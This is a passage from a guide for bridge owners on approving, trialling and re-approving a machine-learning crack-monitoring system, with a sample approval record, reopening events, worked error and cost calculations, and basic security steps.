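1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In practice the versions would be similar, which lowers the figure, but a supplier that reports only the successful attempt still makes the result look much better than it is. The limits should therefore come with a maximum number of attempts and a requirement to report every attempt.

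The owner should set the limits on false alarms and misses according to what it can cope with. If engineers can investigate 12 alarms a year, the limit on false alarms is 12. If the plan can tolerate at most one missed crack in ten, the owner should keep to that limit even if no supplier has data from enough cracked bridges to show that its system meets it. In that case, the evidence isn't good enough for this use, and the owner should choose a less demanding use rather than relax the limit.

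The reviewer should have no financial interest in the sale, which excludes the supplier's usual test laboratory and any consultant who will be paid to install the sensors. Someone from a university or another bridge authority may be suitable. The reviewer reports whether the system met the limits, and the owner's engineer, who is responsible for the bridge, signs the decision.

### A trial in which the model changes nothing

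Next, the model runs on the bridge while the inspection timetable stays unchanged. Thapa and colleagues similarly recommend starting with read-only operation and expanding a system's authority in stages, with the option of returning to the previous stage.

The rule that the model changes nothing during the trial applies only when it raises no alarms. If it raises alarms for a week, an engineer should look into them, because nobody could defend ignoring a warning on the grounds that the trial wasn't over.

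Two years would cover two winters and at least one scheduled visit. If the model raised 10 false alarms in that time, the true average could plausibly lie between about 2.4 and 9.2 a year. The range would be wider if the alarms came in bursts during bad weather. Even so, the result would be decent evidence that 12 alarms a year would be manageable.

If a serious crack starts on a bridge once every 50 years on average, a two-year trial on one bridge has only about a 4% chance of including one. Two-year trials on forty bridges would have about an 80% chance of including at least one, with 1.6 expected. Owners who share their trial records are therefore much more likely to find out whether the model detects a serious crack, although one or two cracks wouldn't be enough to establish its miss rate.

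If the trial goes well, the owner can increase reliance in steps:

1. An alarm can bring a visit forward, but silence doesn't delay one.
2. The interval rises to 30 months.
3. The interval rises to four years.

The second step may not need the model. If a crack takes three years to become dangerous and inspectors reliably find it, visits every 30 months leave at least six months to respond. The model would then be a backup in case the growth estimate is wrong. The third step relies on the model to catch every crack that becomes dangerous between visits, so it requires much stronger evidence.

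### The record for the bridge

The bridge owner has now finished the examination and the trial, and the record fits on a page. All of its entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | 12 accelerometers, one logger, one frozen version of the model |
| Use requested | Skip every second visit if the model has reported "undamaged" for two years |
| False alarms | Limit: 12 a year. Result: 10 in two years. Met |
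| Missed cracks | Limit: 1 in 10. Result: 4 missed of 10 on other structures. Not met |
| Replayed files | Limit: an alarm or "no result". Result: "undamaged" throughout. Not met |
| Availability | Limit: a valid result for 95% of readings. Result: 91%, with most gaps in frost. Not met |
| Response to alarms | Limit: one day. Result: 7 hours at most in four unannounced tests. Met |
| **Decision** | **Approved: an alarm may bring a visit forward. Refused: skipping or delaying visits, closing the road automatically** |
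| Conditions | Visits every two years, no public internet access to the logger, separate displacement gauge on the pier |
| Main doubt | Nobody knows how this bridge's vibrations would change if it cracked |
| Reviewer | Engineer from another authority, with no ties to the supplier |
| Expiry | Two years after signature, or earlier if an event reopens the approval |

The refusal doesn't depend on any one result. The monitoring missed four of ten cracks, but ten is a small sample, and a supplier could argue that the other structures were unusually difficult. Even if it scored better on ordinary cracks, a four-year interval would leave the bridge exposed to anyone with the cabin key and some old files.

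The model failed three of its five limits but can still be approved for a less demanding use. The owner set those limits for skipping visits, and under the approved use the crew still comes on the usual dates. If the model detects a crack, the owner may learn of it up to two years earlier. The model also raises about five false alarms a year. An owner who thinks that is too many for a crack that might appear once in 50 years could reasonably decline to buy the system.

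The owner could apply again for longer intervals. The application would need signed and numbered sensor readings, and results from blind tests on cracks in several bridges of similar construction.

### What reopens the approval

An approval covers one version of the model, on one bridge, for one use. The contract should require the supplier to report changes on its side, and the owner should keep a log of changes to the bridge.

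| Event | What to repeat | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or an update | Data checks, blind test, attack test | Keep the approved version |
| A new or moved sensor | Sensor-fault tests, a run with parked lorries of known weight | Treat affected results as "no result" |
| Strengthening, resurfacing or damage to the structure | New baseline that includes a winter | Use the output as information only |
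| A newly published attack | Threat model, then the attack test if it applies | Don't count silence as evidence |
| A missed event | Everything that relied on the old miss rate | Don't count silence as evidence |
| A new use | The whole examination, from the scope | Keep to the old use |

An owner who has already lengthened the inspection interval should return to two-year visits whenever silence stops counting as evidence.

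Retraining is the event owners are most likely to leave unexamined, because it is usually presented as an improvement. CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new data, which is hard to reconcile with an approval for one fixed version. The owner can do both by using ENIQ's arrangement, which runs the new version beside the approved one until the new one qualifies. The tester should compare the two versions case by case. If each detects 18 of 20 damage cases, their recall is the same, but the new version may miss two cases that the old one caught.

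A missed event should change the owner's opinion sharply. Suppose the owner was 90% sure that the model missed one case in ten and thought there was a 10% chance that it missed half. After one miss, the chance that it is the worse model becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36%

A second miss raises it to about 74%. The owner can also make this update using minor damage, which crews find much more often than serious cracks. Whenever they find damage of a type and size that the model is supposed to detect, the owner can check whether it did.

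The approval expires after two years even if nothing on the list happens, because some changes are too gradual to count as events. Bearings stiffen, traffic gets heavier and people who understand the system retire.

### Who pays

The supplier should pay for tests of the model itself, since it can spread the cost over all its sales. The owner should pay for anything specific to the bridge, such as the baseline, the trial and the fallback. The owner, or a group of owners, should choose the reviewer even if the supplier pays the fee, because a reviewer who depends on the supplier for the next job has a reason to be lenient.

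The savings from one bridge are unlikely to cover all this. Let E be the cost of examining the model, s the cost of sensors, upkeep and local tests for each bridge, and v the saving per bridge. Sharing the examination pays off when the number of bridges N is greater than

E / (v − s)

Over 20 years, moving from two-year to four-year visits saves five visits. At €6,000 a visit, v is €30,000. If s is €20,000 and E is €300,000, the owners need more than 30 bridges to save money. These prices are invented. If the equipment and its upkeep cost more than €30,000 per bridge, the owners lose money however many bridges they have. The calculation leaves out the benefit of finding damage early, which could be worth far more than the saved visits and doesn't depend on skipping any.

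A national road agency could pay for the examination once and let smaller authorities use the results. It is also better placed than they are to collect recordings from bridges due for demolition. The supplier's documents may not include everything the owner needs, because the Omnibus simplified documentation duties for small and mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The contract therefore has to list the documents the owner needs.

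An owner with one or two bridges and no specialist staff can still keep the two-year visits, change the default password, take the modem off the public internet, ask the supplier for figures on missed damage, broken down by type, and test once a year whether an alarm reaches anyone. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. If the supplier won't provide those figures, the money is probably better spent on a displacement gauge and the next inspection.
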